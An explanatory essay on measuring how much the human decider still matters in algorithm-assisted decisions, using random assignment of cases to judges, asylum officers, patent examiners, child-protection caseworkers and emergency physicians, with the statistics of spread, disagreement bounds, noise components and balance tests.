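# Random assignment of decision-makers as a measure of human influence on AI-assisted decisions

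## Measuring human influence by asking whether it matters who decides

In many institutions, chance determines which official handles a case. Clerks in US asylum offices distribute applications among officers at random, a patent application goes to one of several examiners in a technical unit, and a hospital patient sees whichever doctor is on shift. Researchers use such arrangements to measure how much an outcome depends on who decides it. If chance alone assigns the cases, every official receives much the same mix, so lasting differences between their decisions come from the officials themselves. The comparison works equally well when an algorithm advises the officials. It then measures how much the human still matters once they have its score or recommendation, which is otherwise hard to observe.

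The decider is the person with authority over a case, such as a judge, examiner, caseworker, doctor or reviewer. The advice is the score, prediction or recommendation that an algorithm gives the decider.

### Two caseworkers and one queue

Imagine a child-protection hotline with two caseworkers, A and B. Reports of possible abuse or neglect arrive in a single queue, and a lottery picks who handles each one. The caseworker can screen a report in, which sends an investigator to the family, or screen it out. For each report, the caseworker sees a risk score from 1 to 20, which software calculates the same way whoever handles the report. After a year, each has handled 500 reports. A has screened in 40% and B 60%.

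The lottery gave A and B comparable families, and the software gave them the same advice, so the gap between their rates comes from the difference between A and B themselves. If A's 500 reports had gone to B, about 100 more families would have been investigated. If the score alone had decided every case, the two rates would have been nearly equal.

When cases are assigned at random, the gap between two caseworkers' decision rates nearly measures the difference in how they decide, but luck in which cases each receives also contributes. Two caseworkers with identical habits and 500 reports each would typically end up about 3 percentage points apart, so a gap of 20 points is far too large to be explained by luck. With 25 reports each, the typical chance gap is about 14 points, so a gap of 20 would be weak evidence that they decide differently.

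"The person" here includes everything that comes with drawing A rather than B, not only temperament. *Patent Trial and Appeal Board's Consistency-Enhancing Function* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2019) reviews what drives such differences among US patent examiners. Examiners grant more patents after promotions that leave them less time per application, and those who joined the office in a permissive period keep granting more for the rest of their careers. The gap between A and B shows that it matters who decides, but doesn't explain why.

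A decider's leniency is the rate at which they make the favourable decision on comparable cases. If the favourable decision for a family is not to be investigated, A's leniency is 60% and B's is 40%.

### Why the lottery matters

Now suppose that a supervisor, not a lottery, assigns the reports, and that A and B have the same standards. Each screens in 80% of serious reports and 20% of minor ones. The supervisor trusts B with difficult families, so two thirds of B's reports are serious, compared with one third of A's. A then screens in 40% of reports and B 60%. These rates are the same as before, but here swapping the caseworkers would change nothing.

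We cannot distinguish between the two explanations from the rates alone. Statistical adjustment can account only for what the files record, and the supervisor may have acted on something unrecorded, such as the caller's tone.

Let $D_i(j)$ be the decision that decider $j$ would make on case $i$, with 1 for the favourable decision and 0 for the other. The leniency of $j$ is the average of $D_i(j)$ over all the cases in the pool, including those that went to somebody else. This average can't be observed directly because the files record $j$'s decisions only on the cases $j$ received. Random assignment makes those cases a fair sample of the pool, so the rate of favourable decisions among them is an unbiased estimate of $j$'s leniency. Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie (2025), in *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics*, state that which decider a case goes to must be unrelated both to how the case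 would turn out under either decision and to what each decider would do with it. They point out that this condition fails when certain judges sit only at certain hours or specialise in certain kinds of case.

Few institutions assign cases by pure lottery. Quasi-random assignment is much more common. In this arrangement, a rota, shift plan or administrative habit distributes cases regardless of their merits, once a few known factors are held fixed. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) calls these factors the necessary controls and gives the example of the US Patent Office, which classifies each application by technology and sends it to a group of specialist examiners called an "art unit". Within the art unit, the application goes effectively at random to one of the examiners working there at the time. A researcher can therefore compare examiners in the same unit and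 the same year. Comparing a software specialist with a biotechnology specialist would mostly reflect the difference between the two fields.

Hospitals and courts offer similar opportunities where shifts or rotas decide who is on duty. Hotlines may too, but the way they assign staff and referrals can bias the comparison. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes a large county in the western United States where small teams screen referrals in morning and afternoon sessions. A hotline supervisor chooses which referrals go to which team, and staff sign up for sessions that suit their schedules. The average risk score was 11 in both sessions, but the afternoon had a larger share of referrals in the lowest risk band (30%, against 27% in the morning) and in the highest (18%, against 16%). These differences are modest but larger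 than chance would readily produce in more than 12,000 referrals, so anyone comparing the teams would first have to account for them.

### From courtroom disparities to natural experiments

Concern about fairness motivated the earliest studies of this kind. Chyn and colleagues trace them to 1932, when criminologists in New Jersey compared trial judges who had received convicted defendants at random. The harshest judge imprisoned 57.7% of them and the most lenient 33.6%. The 1932 study also described an experiment in which more than a hundred mathematics teachers graded the same exam and gave marks from 28 to 92. In 1940 Robert Jackson, who served as US Attorney General, told Congress that it was "obviously repugnant" for a sentence to depend on which judge heard the case.

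That remark opens *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007), the best-known study of this kind. It uses records from the US asylum system, including 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers over seven years and 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges. Clerks assign cases to officers at random within each regional office, so the study compares officers only with colleagues in the same office. Because the offices see different populations, it also limits the comparison to countries that produce many successful claims and, where possible, to a single nationality.

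The study used a deliberately lenient test for outliers. An officer counted as one only if their grant rate was more than 50% above or below the office's average. In an office that grants 35% of claims, that means below 17.5% or above 52.5%. Even so, 60% of the officers in one office were outliers on Chinese claims, with some granting none and others as many as 68%. In the Miami immigration court, a Colombian applicant had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another.

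The 83-point gap overstates how far two typical judges differ, because the Miami pair is the most extreme in its court and such an extreme partly reflects chance. More reliable evidence is that half of the Miami judges departed from the court's average on Colombian cases by more than 50%. For comparison, Ramji-Nogales and colleagues cite a study of federal sentencing in 1986 and 1987 that found a disparity between judges of about 17%, or five months of prison. A disparity of that size helped justify a federal statute imposing sentencing guidelines.

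Frakes and Wasserman report that US patent examiners also differ sharply in how often they grant patents. They count more than 8,000 examiners, who made over 600,000 decisions in 2017.

Economists used the same disparities to study the effects of punishment. If defendants are assigned by chance to harsh or mild judges, the assignment is in effect an experiment. Chyn and colleagues credit Jeffrey Kling's 2006 study of how the length of a prison term affects later earnings as the pioneering work, though Joel Waldfogel had used differences between judges in 1995. They count at least 136 studies since, on subjects that include bail, bankruptcy, foster care, disability benefits and medical treatment.

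Disparity research uses random assignment to measure differences between deciders. What economists call a leniency design uses those differences to learn how the decision itself affects people. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues explain it with two patent examiners, one lenient and one strict, who are assigned applications by coin flip, so both get the same mix of firms. If the lenient examiner's firms go on to file more patents, the additional grants must be the reason, provided that the examiner affected the firms in no other way.

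That proviso separates the two purposes in practice. Chyn and colleagues give the example of a bail judge who decides both whether to release defendants and whether they get a court-appointed lawyer. If one judge's defendants fare better at trial, the cause may be the release or the lawyer, so a leniency design breaks down. Disparity research is unaffected, because the judge still causes the difference in release rates. The two purposes also differ when deciders agree. A finding that all judges release the same share of comparable defendants is a valid result for disparity research, but it rules out a leniency design because no defendant received a different decision by chance.

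### Why a human's final say leaves the question open

Institutions that adopt algorithms often justify them by pointing to the human who makes the final decision. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes how two American state supreme courts did this for criminal sentencing. Indiana's court accepted risk scores in 2010, and Wisconsin's did so in 2016 in a case about the commercial score COMPAS. Both reasoned that trial judges retain discretion over how much weight to give the scores.

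A judge who is formally free to reject the software's advice may read the score, ignore it and decide as before, or may sign whatever the software recommends. The advice can change such judges' decisions. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation, and found that a lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases.

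The obvious way to measure human influence is to count overrides, the final decisions that depart from the advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports on a randomized trial of a bail risk score in which the judge went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. Because the trial covered only one judge, it doesn't show whether a defendant would have fared differently before another.

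Override counts can also miss differences between deciders. In the hotline example, suppose that following the score exactly would screen in 50% of reports. A overrides it in 10% of reports, always to screen out, and B overrides it in 10%, always to screen in. Their override rates are the same, but A screens in 40% of reports and B screens in 60%.

Comparing decision-makers under random assignment measures how much the outcome still depends on the human after the advice has arrived, which the counts miss. This is one component of what may be called residual human influence. It is probably sizeable in some places, since *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges in Virginia varied widely in whether and how they followed a risk assessment tool's recommendations.

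A large difference between deciders does not mean that they decide well, however. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who could overrule an algorithm and found that 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they did so, most of them no better than random. The judges clearly mattered, but mostly for the worse. In older work, Ramji-Nogales and colleagues treated a wide gap between adjudicators as a defect that training and better appellate review should reduce. Where people oversee an algorithm, such a gap is also evidence that their oversight is more than a formality, and both readings can be right about the same figures.

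The main limit of the method is that it detects only differences between people, so it can miss influence that they all exert in the same way. Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, may have had this kind of shared influence. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a finding that they cut the gap in screen-in rates between Black and white children to 9%, from the 20% that the algorithm alone would have produced.

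Several recent experiments randomize access to the advice rather than who decides. In *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), teams screening 4,681 child-protection cases could consult a risk score for a randomly chosen part of them. Injury-related hospital admissions fell by 21% among the children whose teams had access, while the overall rate of investigation stayed the same. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), supervisors in Northampton County received a score for a random subset of 4,752 referrals. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk.

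Such trials are the right way to find out what the score changes, but they do not show how much the decision in a child's case depends on who is on the team. Grimon and Mills could not easily have measured this, because their teams of about five people, drawn from a pool of some 170, changed from day to day in ways that were not random.

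## Choosing the quantity to estimate

A researcher can compare the two hotline caseworkers by their final decisions, by how often each overrides the score, or by what later happens to the children. The comparison can come out differently for each outcome, so the researcher has to choose one before looking at the data. The researcher has to choose the summary statistic just as carefully, because a difference that looks tiny on one scale can look large on another.

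### Decisions, overrides and later results

Suppose that following the score exactly would screen in 50% of reports. A always follows it. B overrides it in 20% of reports, half of them to screen in and half to screen out, so B also screens in 50%. A and B are equally lenient in their final decisions, but their override rates differ by 20 points. In the earlier hotline example, the override rates were equal and the screen-in rates differed by 20 points. Neither comparison measures how the children fare. B's families may do better than A's if B overrides the score when it has misjudged a child, and may do worse if B overrides carelessly.

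The final decision is usually the best main outcome. Every case has one, both before and after the tool is introduced, and researchers can record it without deciding what the software advised. Overrides exist only once there is advice. If the tool gives a score from 1 to 20 rather than a recommendation, a researcher also has to choose the cut-off above which screening out a report counts as an override, and the override rate depends on that choice.

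Some systems issue an explicit recommendation, as in the Kentucky bail reform that Albright studied. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* recounts that judges there were more likely to override the recommended default with harsher conditions for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. A single override rate for each judge would hide this disparity, as well as whether the overrides improved decisions. The same paper cites a study in which child-welfare workers departed from the score more often when it was wrong, and another in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

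Institutions ultimately care about later results, but these are harder to use than the decisions themselves. In some fields, nobody agrees on which result would prove a decision right. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* avoids this problem in university admissions by measuring only whether decisions changed. For each of 19,545 applications, admissions officers saw a score from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random. The models put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, yet a more favourable score did not meaningfully raise the chance of admission. In other fields, the result is clear but visible after only one of the two possible decisions, which is known as the selective labels problem. For example, courts can observe whether defendants reoffend on release only if a judge releases them.

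A study can reach different conclusions from a decision and from the outcome that follows it, even when the outcome is clear and recorded for everyone. Coussens and Ly (2024), in *Variation in Emergency Department Physician Admitting Practices and Subsequent Mortality*, compared 2,098 physicians with colleagues in the same department, using about 2.1 million visits to 105 emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The comparison held fixed the time of arrival, the room, the patient's age and sex, and the triage severity rating. Among patients with chest pain, a physician at the 90th percentile of admission rates admitted 56.6%, compared with 32.6% for one at the 10th percentile. Physicians' admission rates were unrelated to how ill their patients had been before the visit.

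Patients of physicians who admitted more were no less likely to die within a week, thirty days or a year. Comparing physicians only on deaths would therefore have missed how much the choice of physician affected admissions. Patients with chest pain who saw a high-admitting physician spent an average of 1.96 days in hospital over the following month, against 1.54 for those who saw a low-admitting one. Coussens and Ly acknowledge that admission may have benefits that mortality does not measure, such as reassurance or less illness.

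Differences between decision-makers are also smaller in later outcomes than in the decisions themselves. If one in every hundred additional admissions had saved a life, a gap of 24 percentage points in admissions would have lowered mortality by only 0.24 points. Chest-pain patients had an average mortality of 1.3%, and a difference of 0.24 points would probably have been detectable across some 800,000 visits. An office with ten caseworkers handling 500 reports each would have little chance of detecting a difference that small.

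After choosing an outcome, the researcher must decide which cases to count. Fischman (2014), in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, works out what decision records can reveal about disagreement between judges, using immigration courts as the example. Applicants there sometimes abandon or withdraw their claims, and many studies leave those cases out. Fischman found that applicants gave up more often when their judge was less likely to grant asylum, so leaving out these cases makes strict judges look more lenient than they are. Whether a case is counted must therefore not depend on which decision-maker received it.

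### The spread and how to read it

A decider effect is the difference between one decider's true leniency and the average true leniency of the deciders who could have received the same cases. The spread, written σ, is the standard deviation of these effects in percentage points. Sampling noise makes observed rates vary more than true ones, so researchers have to remove it before reporting σ.

A researcher can weight decision-makers equally or by caseload. Equal weighting describes the staff, with a part-timer who has 20 cases counting as much as a colleague who has 500. Weighting by caseload describes what a random applicant faces, which is usually more relevant.

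The spread becomes easier to interpret as the expected gap between two deciders drawn at random. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of √2 σ. The average size of a normal variable with mean zero, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. So

$$\text{expected gap} = \sqrt{2}\,\sigma \times \sqrt{2/\pi} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 1.13\,\sigma.$$

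The factor of 1.13 is fairly accurate for other shapes of distribution. It is 1.15, the highest possible value, if the effects are evenly spread over a range, and 1.0 if half the deciders share one rate and half share another. It fails when a few outliers produce most of the spread. If 99 deciders out of 100 have identical rates and the other's is 50 points higher, σ is about 5 points, but two deciders drawn at random differ by only 1 point on average. A study should therefore show the distribution of effects as well as its standard deviation.

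Many papers instead report how much of the variance in outcomes the decider explains, often as an R². A yes-or-no outcome with an average rate of p has a variance of p(1−p). That variance has two parts. One is the variance between deciders, σ², and the other is the average variance among the cases of a single decider. The decider's share is therefore

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{p(1-p)}.$$

If the mean grant rate p is 0.5 and the standard deviation σ across deciders is 0.05 (5 percentage points), the share of variance in outcomes due to the decider is 0.0025/0.25, or 1%. Yet a decider one σ above the mean grants 55% of cases, and a decider one σ below grants 45%. If each handles 1,000 comparable cases, the first grants 100 more than the second.

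| Spread σ | Expected gap between two random deciders | Gap between deciders one σ above and below the mean | Share of variance at p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2.3 points | 4 points | 0.16% |
| 5 points | 5.6 points | 10 points | 1% |
| 10 points | 11.3 points | 20 points | 4% |
| 20 points | 22.6 points | 40 points | 16% |

The share is small because it measures how well the decider's identity predicts the result of a single case. Someone who knows only that the 55% decider got a case will guess the result correctly 55% of the time, barely better than a coin flip. Most of the variation comes from the cases, as one would hope in a working institution. For the applicant, the relevant number is the 10-point change in their own chances.

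Coussens and Ly report that the emergency physician's identity explained 9.3% of the variation in admissions for chest pain and 3.0% for abdominal pain. They list this as a limitation, a sign that many other factors matter. But for chest pain, the triage severity rating explained only 4.4% and the patient's age 5.8%, and both are well-known predictors of admission. By this measure, the physician's identity mattered at least as much as either of them.

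The reported share of 9.3% is also higher than the formula gives. If the physicians' effects are normally distributed, the 90th and 10th percentiles are 2.56σ apart, so a 24-point gap implies a σ of about 9.4 points and a share of about 3.6%. The two calculations probably hold different things fixed. Variance shares from different studies are comparable only if the studies count the same differences.

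The share also changes with the base rate. If a new tool lowered the average grant rate from 50% to 10% and σ stayed at 5 points, the share would rise from 1% of the variance to 2.8%. For comparisons over time, σ in percentage points is therefore the safer measure, reported with the average rate.

Patent examiners differ much more. Frakes and Wasserman report an average grant rate of about 67%, with a standard deviation across examiners of about 20 points. By the formulas above, two random examiners would differ by roughly 23 points, and the examiner would account for 18% of the variance. The 20-point figure overstates σ because it pools examiners from different technologies and includes sampling noise. The distribution narrows somewhat once Frakes and Wasserman adjust for technology, year, experience and pay grade, but it remains far wider than chance would produce.

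### Equal rates can hide disagreement

Spread measures differences in rates, so two deciders with the same rate contribute nothing to it, even if they would decide every case differently. Fischman describes two judges who each find for the plaintiff in 50% of the same cases. They may agree on every case, disagree on every case, or both decide by coin flip.

Random assignment can't tell these situations apart, because each case has only one decision. It does limit how much disagreement is possible. Let p and q now stand for the rates of two particular deciders, and let a be the share of cases that both would grant. They disagree on the cases that only one of them would grant, so the share in dispute is

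$$d = (p-a)+(q-a) = p+q-2a.$$

The overlap a cannot exceed the smaller of p and q, and it cannot be less than zero or than p+q−1. Substituting these limits gives

$$|p-q| \;\le\; d \;\le\; \min(p+q,\; 2-p-q).$$

If two deciders both grant 50% of cases, the share they would decide differently could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, so you can't tell from their rates how often they would agree. For the hotline caseworkers, with screen-in rates of 40% and 60%, the limits are 20% and 100%. If B had handled A's 500 reports, at least 100 families and possibly all 500 would have had a different decision.

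Fischman checks the limits on two US Supreme Court justices, whose actual rate of disagreement can be observed because they vote on the same cases. From 2000 to 2009, Clarence Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62%. Those rates alone imply that they disagreed in between 33% and 91% of cases. They actually disagreed in 41%, with Ginsburg taking the liberal side and Thomas the conservative one in 37% of cases, and the reverse in 4%. The minimum of 33% is the difference between 37% and 4%, so it is below the true rate by twice the 4%.

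The minimum is exact when there are no reversals, meaning that the more lenient decider grants everything the stricter one would. Economists call this monotonicity. This condition is more plausible for a narrow type of case than for a mixed docket, where a judge may be lenient on one kind of claim and strict on another.

Across a whole office, the average gap between pairs of deciders is likewise the lowest possible rate of disagreement between two of them chosen at random. If the deciders' effects are normally distributed, this minimum is about 1.13σ. Fischman applied this reasoning to 2,593 asylum claims by Chinese applicants in New York's immigration court in 2003. The judges' rates of favourable decisions were spread fairly evenly from 2% to 89%, and two judges chosen at random would have disagreed on between 28.8% and 51.7% of the claims. The upper limit is near one half because, when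 three or more people give yes-or-no answers, at least two must agree.

Sorting claims by type can raise the minimum share of cases on which two deciders must disagree. Suppose two deciders each grant 50% of claims overall, but one grants 70% of family claims and 30% of work claims while the other does the reverse. If the two types are equally common, the deciders must disagree on at least 40% of cases, whereas their overall rates implied a minimum of zero. When an algorithm scores every case, score bands can serve as the types, and they also show whether people respond differently to the same advice.

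Disagreement is the more complete measure of how much it matters who decides, but a researcher with enough cases can estimate the spread, σ, precisely. The range for disagreement stays wide however many cases there are. Fischman warns that the ranges before and after a reform will typically overlap, leaving it unclear whether disagreement rose or fell.

Neither quantity measures accuracy. Two judges who make the same wrong decision in every case are perfectly consistent, and adding a third who decides every case correctly would increase disagreement while reducing error. If each case has a single right answer, wide differences between judges do imply some error, since they cannot all be right. On that assumption, Fischman calculates that at least 20% of the New York claims ended in a wrong decision.

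### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein give names to these different kinds of disagreement in their book *Noise* (2021). They use "noise" for unwanted variation between judgments that ought to be identical, which is broader than the sampling noise that comes from small caseloads. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, summarise the book's central equation:

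$$\text{system noise}^2 = \text{level noise}^2 + \text{pattern noise}^2.$$

Level noise is the consistent difference between deciders in how severe or generous they are on average. Pattern noise is the variation in how they respond to particular cases. The data scientist Vasant Dhar, reviewing the book for the Los Angeles Review of Books, gives the example of a lenient judge who is extremely severe towards repeat offenders. Pattern noise has a stable part, which reflects lasting differences in what people give weight to, and a part called occasion noise, which comes from mood, weather or fatigue. The Conversation gives the example of a fingerprint analyst who looks at the same print twice, with no new information, and reaches different conclusions.

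The spread σ measures level noise. It excludes stable pattern noise when a decider's generosity on some cases offsets severity on others. Occasion noise, such as the effect of good and bad days, averages out over many cases and leaves only some extra sampling noise. The two judges who both find for the plaintiff half the time have no level noise. If they disagree on every case because they hold opposite views, all their noise is stable pattern noise. If they flip coins, it is all occasion noise.

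| Component | What it looks like | Data needed to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Level noise (σ) | One officer grants more often than colleagues on comparable cases | Random assignment, one decision per case |
| Stable pattern noise | Officers with equal rates favour different kinds of applicant | Random assignment for case types in the records; for the rest, several officers on the same case, each deciding it more than once |
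| Occasion noise | An officer would decide the same case differently on another day | The same officer deciding the same case twice |

The spread in overall rates can leave out most of the variation between decision-makers. According to Dhar, the book makes a convincing case that pattern noise usually exceeds level noise. This is true of the two justices. They disagreed in 41% of cases, which corresponds to an average variance between their votes of 0.41 × 0.25, or about 0.103. The difference in their overall rates accounts for 0.165², or about 0.027, roughly a quarter of that variance.

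Some of the remainder arises because votes are yes or no. Even with no reversals, a general difference in leniency would show up only in the cases where one justice voted yes and the other voted no. The level share would then be a third, so a large pattern component doesn't prove that two decision-makers have different values.

Comparing deciders across types of case can measure part of the stable pattern without duplicate decisions. Coussens and Ly did this for the emergency physicians and found a correlation of 0.73 between a physician's admission rates for chest pain and for shortness of breath. The differences between these physicians mostly, but not entirely, carry over from one complaint to the other.

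Going beyond that requires more than one decision on the same case. In what Kahneman calls a noise audit, several people judge the same case. He told UBS that sentences for the same case ranged from 15 days to 15 years in research that included an experiment with 208 US federal judges. If each person judges once, the audit measures total disagreement but doesn't separate stable patterns from occasion noise. Separating them requires the same person to judge the case twice without remembering the first answer. Dhar tested his own marking this way by grading 120 student projects twice, trusting that there were too many to remember.

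A weakness of hypothetical cases, which Fischman discusses, is that a judge filling in a questionnaire hears no advocates, writes no opinion and affects nobody's life. Sentencing councils, where judges independently recommend a sentence for a real offender before discussing it, are more realistic. An institution can get similar evidence by sending a random sample of its live cases to a second reviewer who does not see the first decision.

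## Checking that cases are assigned as good as randomly

Every measure so far assumes that deciders receive similar cases. Offices rarely guarantee this, and staff sometimes wrongly believe that cases are assigned at random. Before calculating any spread, a researcher should find out how cases reach people, decide what to hold fixed, test whether the deciders' cases differ, and check that the files name the right person.

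### Finding out how cases reach people

Manuals, rota sheets and software settings describe the official rule, but the staff who hand out the work know the exceptions. It helps to ask several of them, because their answers can differ. In a patent art unit, for example, a supervisor usually picks the examiner, and Righi and Simcoe (2018), in *Patent Examiner Specialization*, describe how much the method varies. In earlier interviews, some supervisors said they assigned applications essentially at random within a technology, while others gave the oldest waiting application to whoever finished a case. But the supervisors and examiners who spoke to Righi and Simcoe named knowledge of the field as one of the main criteria, along with workload, fairness to applicants and what an examiner needed to learn. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that many units go by the last digit of the serial number.

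Staff can also say whether the office assigns cases one at a time or in batches. If a lottery gives each day's cases to one examiner, 500 cases assigned over 25 days involve only 25 random draws, and one unusual day can give an examiner many similar cases. In that situation, Chyn and colleagues advise calculating uncertainty at the level of the batch or shift.

### Choosing what to hold fixed

The assignment rule determines the necessary controls, which are the facts about a case that change who could have received it. For patents, these are the art unit and the date. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't observe exactly who was available on a given day, so they control for the year instead, assuming that a unit's staff changes slowly. Where people work shifts, a year is far too coarse, and the comparison has to hold the hour and day fixed.

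Other facts help predict the decision without affecting who makes it, such as the number of claims in an application when serial numbers determine the examiner. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues call these precision controls, because including them only reduces noise. If adding them changes the estimated differences between deciders by more than noise would explain, the assignment probably wasn't random or a necessary control is missing.

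Both kinds of control must predate the assignment. Righi and Simcoe found that the main technology class changed during examination for 20% of granted patents, and the subclass for almost 70%, because applicants usually amend their claims along the way. The patent office's public database shows only the latest classification, so a researcher who groups applications by it is partly grouping them by what the examiner did. Righi and Simcoe used the classification at publication instead. Similarly, if caseworkers can edit the data behind a risk score, researchers need to use the score as it stood before the assignment.

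Groups can be too narrow to compare deciders. A group with only one decider allows no comparison, and most patent subclasses contain too few applications per examiner in a year for useful estimates.

### Testing whether case features predict the decider

If chance assigns the cases, nothing known about a case beforehand should help to predict who gets it. The usual test takes one feature, such as a child's age, and compares its average across deciders. Let $x_i$ be the feature for case $i$, $\bar{x}_j$ its average among the $n_j$ cases of decider $j$, and $\bar{x}$ the average in the whole office. For an office with $J$ deciders and $n$ cases, the test statistic is

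$$F=\frac{\sum_j n_j(\bar{x}_j-\bar{x})^2/(J-1)}{\sum_j\sum_{i\in j}(x_i-\bar{x}_j)^2/(n-J)}.$$

The numerator of F measures how much the deciders' averages differ. The denominator measures how much one decider's cases vary, which determines how far apart chance alone would push the averages. Under random assignment, F should be close to 1. With 62 deciders and many cases, chance alone pushes it above about 1.32 only one time in twenty. If there are several offices, the calculation compares each decider only with colleagues in the same office and then pools the results.

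Pooling offices in one F-test causes problems when many deciders have few cases each. Suppose twenty offices of ten caseworkers assign reports by a perfect lottery. In ten small offices, each caseworker gets 5 reports, and half of all families have an earlier report on file. In ten large offices, each caseworker gets 50 reports, and 10% of families have an earlier report. The variance of this yes-or-no feature is 0.25 in the small offices and 0.09 in the large ones. The numerator of F weights all caseworkers equally, so it averages about 0.17. The denominator weights them roughly by their number of reports, so the large offices dominate and it averages about 0.10. F therefore centres on about 1.7 even though assignment is random. With this many caseworkers, the textbook cut-off is about 1.18, so the test would reject a fair lottery almost every time. If the feature varied less in the small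 offices, F would be too low and the test would miss real departures from random assignment.

*Testing Many Restrictions Under Heteroskedasticity* (Anatolyev and Sølvsten, 2020) studies this failure in general. In its simulations, conventional tests almost always rejected a true hypothesis in some configurations. The paper's corrected test keeps the F statistic but calculates the cut-off from the data, allowing for unequal variances. It uses leave-out estimation, which estimates the noise in each observation from a calculation that excludes that observation. The corrected test was accurate in samples of only 100. Where the ordinary test is also valid, the corrected test can be up to about 15 percentage points less likely to detect a real difference.

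A permutation test is easier to explain to an institution. The researcher shuffles the deciders' names among the cases within each office, recalculates F, and repeats this about a thousand times. If the real F is higher than all but ten of a thousand shuffled values, a fair lottery would produce an F that high about 1% of the time. In the twenty offices, the shuffled values would also centre on 1.7, so the real F would no longer look suspicious. The shuffling has to follow the office's actual assignment rule, so if the office allocates cases in batches, the researcher shuffles batches.

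We can also test whether lenient deciders receive different cases from strict ones. Chyn and colleagues explain that this test is better at detecting imbalances related to leniency, while comparing all the deciders also detects other imbalances. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues warn against regressing a feature on each decider's calculated leniency, because with many deciders and controls the calculation itself can create a correlation. They again use a leave-out estimator. In their data on 32,514 first-time patent applications by startups, examiners who granted more patents were no more likely to receive firms with venture capital (coefficient −0.024, standard error 0.035). Of the eight features they tested, one was significant at the 5% level and none at the 1% level. If the eight tests were independent, random assignment would produce at least one result significant at the 5% level about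 a third of the time.

With a large enough caseload, even a trivial imbalance becomes statistically significant, so the size of an imbalance matters more than its significance. To judge the size, one can predict each decision from the features known before assignment, ignoring who decided, and then average the predictions for each decider. If these averages differ by 1 percentage point while the actual decision rates differ by 10, the recorded features explain little of the gap. No test covers features missing from the files, so passing one adds support when the assignment rule is known but doesn't make up for not knowing the rule.

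### Patent examiners who specialise

Several economists had treated the assignment of patent applications within art units as more or less random. Righi and Simcoe tested this on 2,717,032 applications filed between late 2000 and the end of 2012 and handled by 12,338 examiners in 590 art units. They left out follow-up applications, which usually go back to the original examiner and would have made examiners look more specialised than they were.

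If applications are assigned randomly, an examiner who handles 5% of an art unit's applications should also receive about 5% of those in any one technology subclass. Righi and Simcoe tested this for every subclass with more than 20 applications in the same unit and year. About 1% of these tests should reject random assignment at the 1% level by chance, but 27.5% did. A second test, which compared whole art units with simulated random allocation, rejected in 25% of cases. Rejection isn't automatic, since the second test rejected for just 0.7% of software and computer architecture units, against 56% in chemical and materials engineering.

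Righi and Simcoe also ran F tests on the number of related filings and the length of the first claim, two features that hint at an application's value and breadth. Between 4% and 34% of the tests, depending on the field, rejected random assignment at the 1% level. Holding the subclass fixed reduced this to between 3% and 18%, so technology explains much of the imbalance but not all. Among pairs of applications in the same unit, year and subclass, 11% had the same examiner. The chance was 2.6 percentage points higher when the titles and abstracts were one standard deviation more similar, and 2.5 points higher when the same organisation had filed both.

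This matters for the spread if applications in some technologies deserve a patent more often than in others, because an examiner's grant rate then reflects both the examiner's strictness and the field. Grant rates are about 3 points lower for each standard deviation of specialisation. Righi and Simcoe suggest that specialists find earlier inventions more easily, which would be a real difference between examiners. But specialists would also grant fewer patents if they worked in fields where fewer applications deserve one, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

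The bias from non-random assignment may still be modest. When Righi and Simcoe held the subclass fixed, the measured link between an examiner's leniency and the grant of a patent changed by only 5 to 10%. This fits the good balance among startups, because examiners can receive different technologies without the lenient ones receiving better applications. They conclude that researchers can't justify their studies by assuming that matching is generally random, and must argue each case separately.

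### Emergency physicians who choose their patients

A rota can assign doctors to shifts at random and still let them choose among waiting patients. *Association of Clinical Characteristics With Variation in Emergency Physician Preferences for Patients* (Chang and Obermeyer, 2020) examines a large academic hospital where this happened. Several physicians worked at once, and each signed up for patients after seeing their age, sex, main complaint and triage score on a screen. The data cover 294,915 visits and 62 physicians from 2010 to 2015.

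Chang and Obermeyer held the time of arrival fixed and found that physicians still saw different kinds of patients. The F-statistics were 2.2 for age, 1.7 for other illnesses and 4.7 for the urgency recorded by the triage nurse, all far larger than chance would explain. The fifth of physicians with the oldest patients saw people 1.8 years older on average than the fifth with the youngest. Physicians' choices of patients also changed during a shift, and the last patients a physician took on were 5.1 years younger than the first.

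These differences are small for any one patient, but they distort comparisons between physicians. Chang and Obermeyer ranked the physicians by average charges, then recalculated the ranking as if no physician had chosen their patients. Of the 62 physicians, 48 moved to a different fifth of the ranking, including 9 of the 12 most expensive. Some of the movement is probably noise, since the correction used estimated preferences. The reported gap in illness scores between the highest and lowest fifths (1.8 against 0.4) also looks too large for an F of 1.7 with nearly 5,000 visits per physician. The evidence that physicians chose their patients is stronger than the evidence on how much this distorted the ranking.

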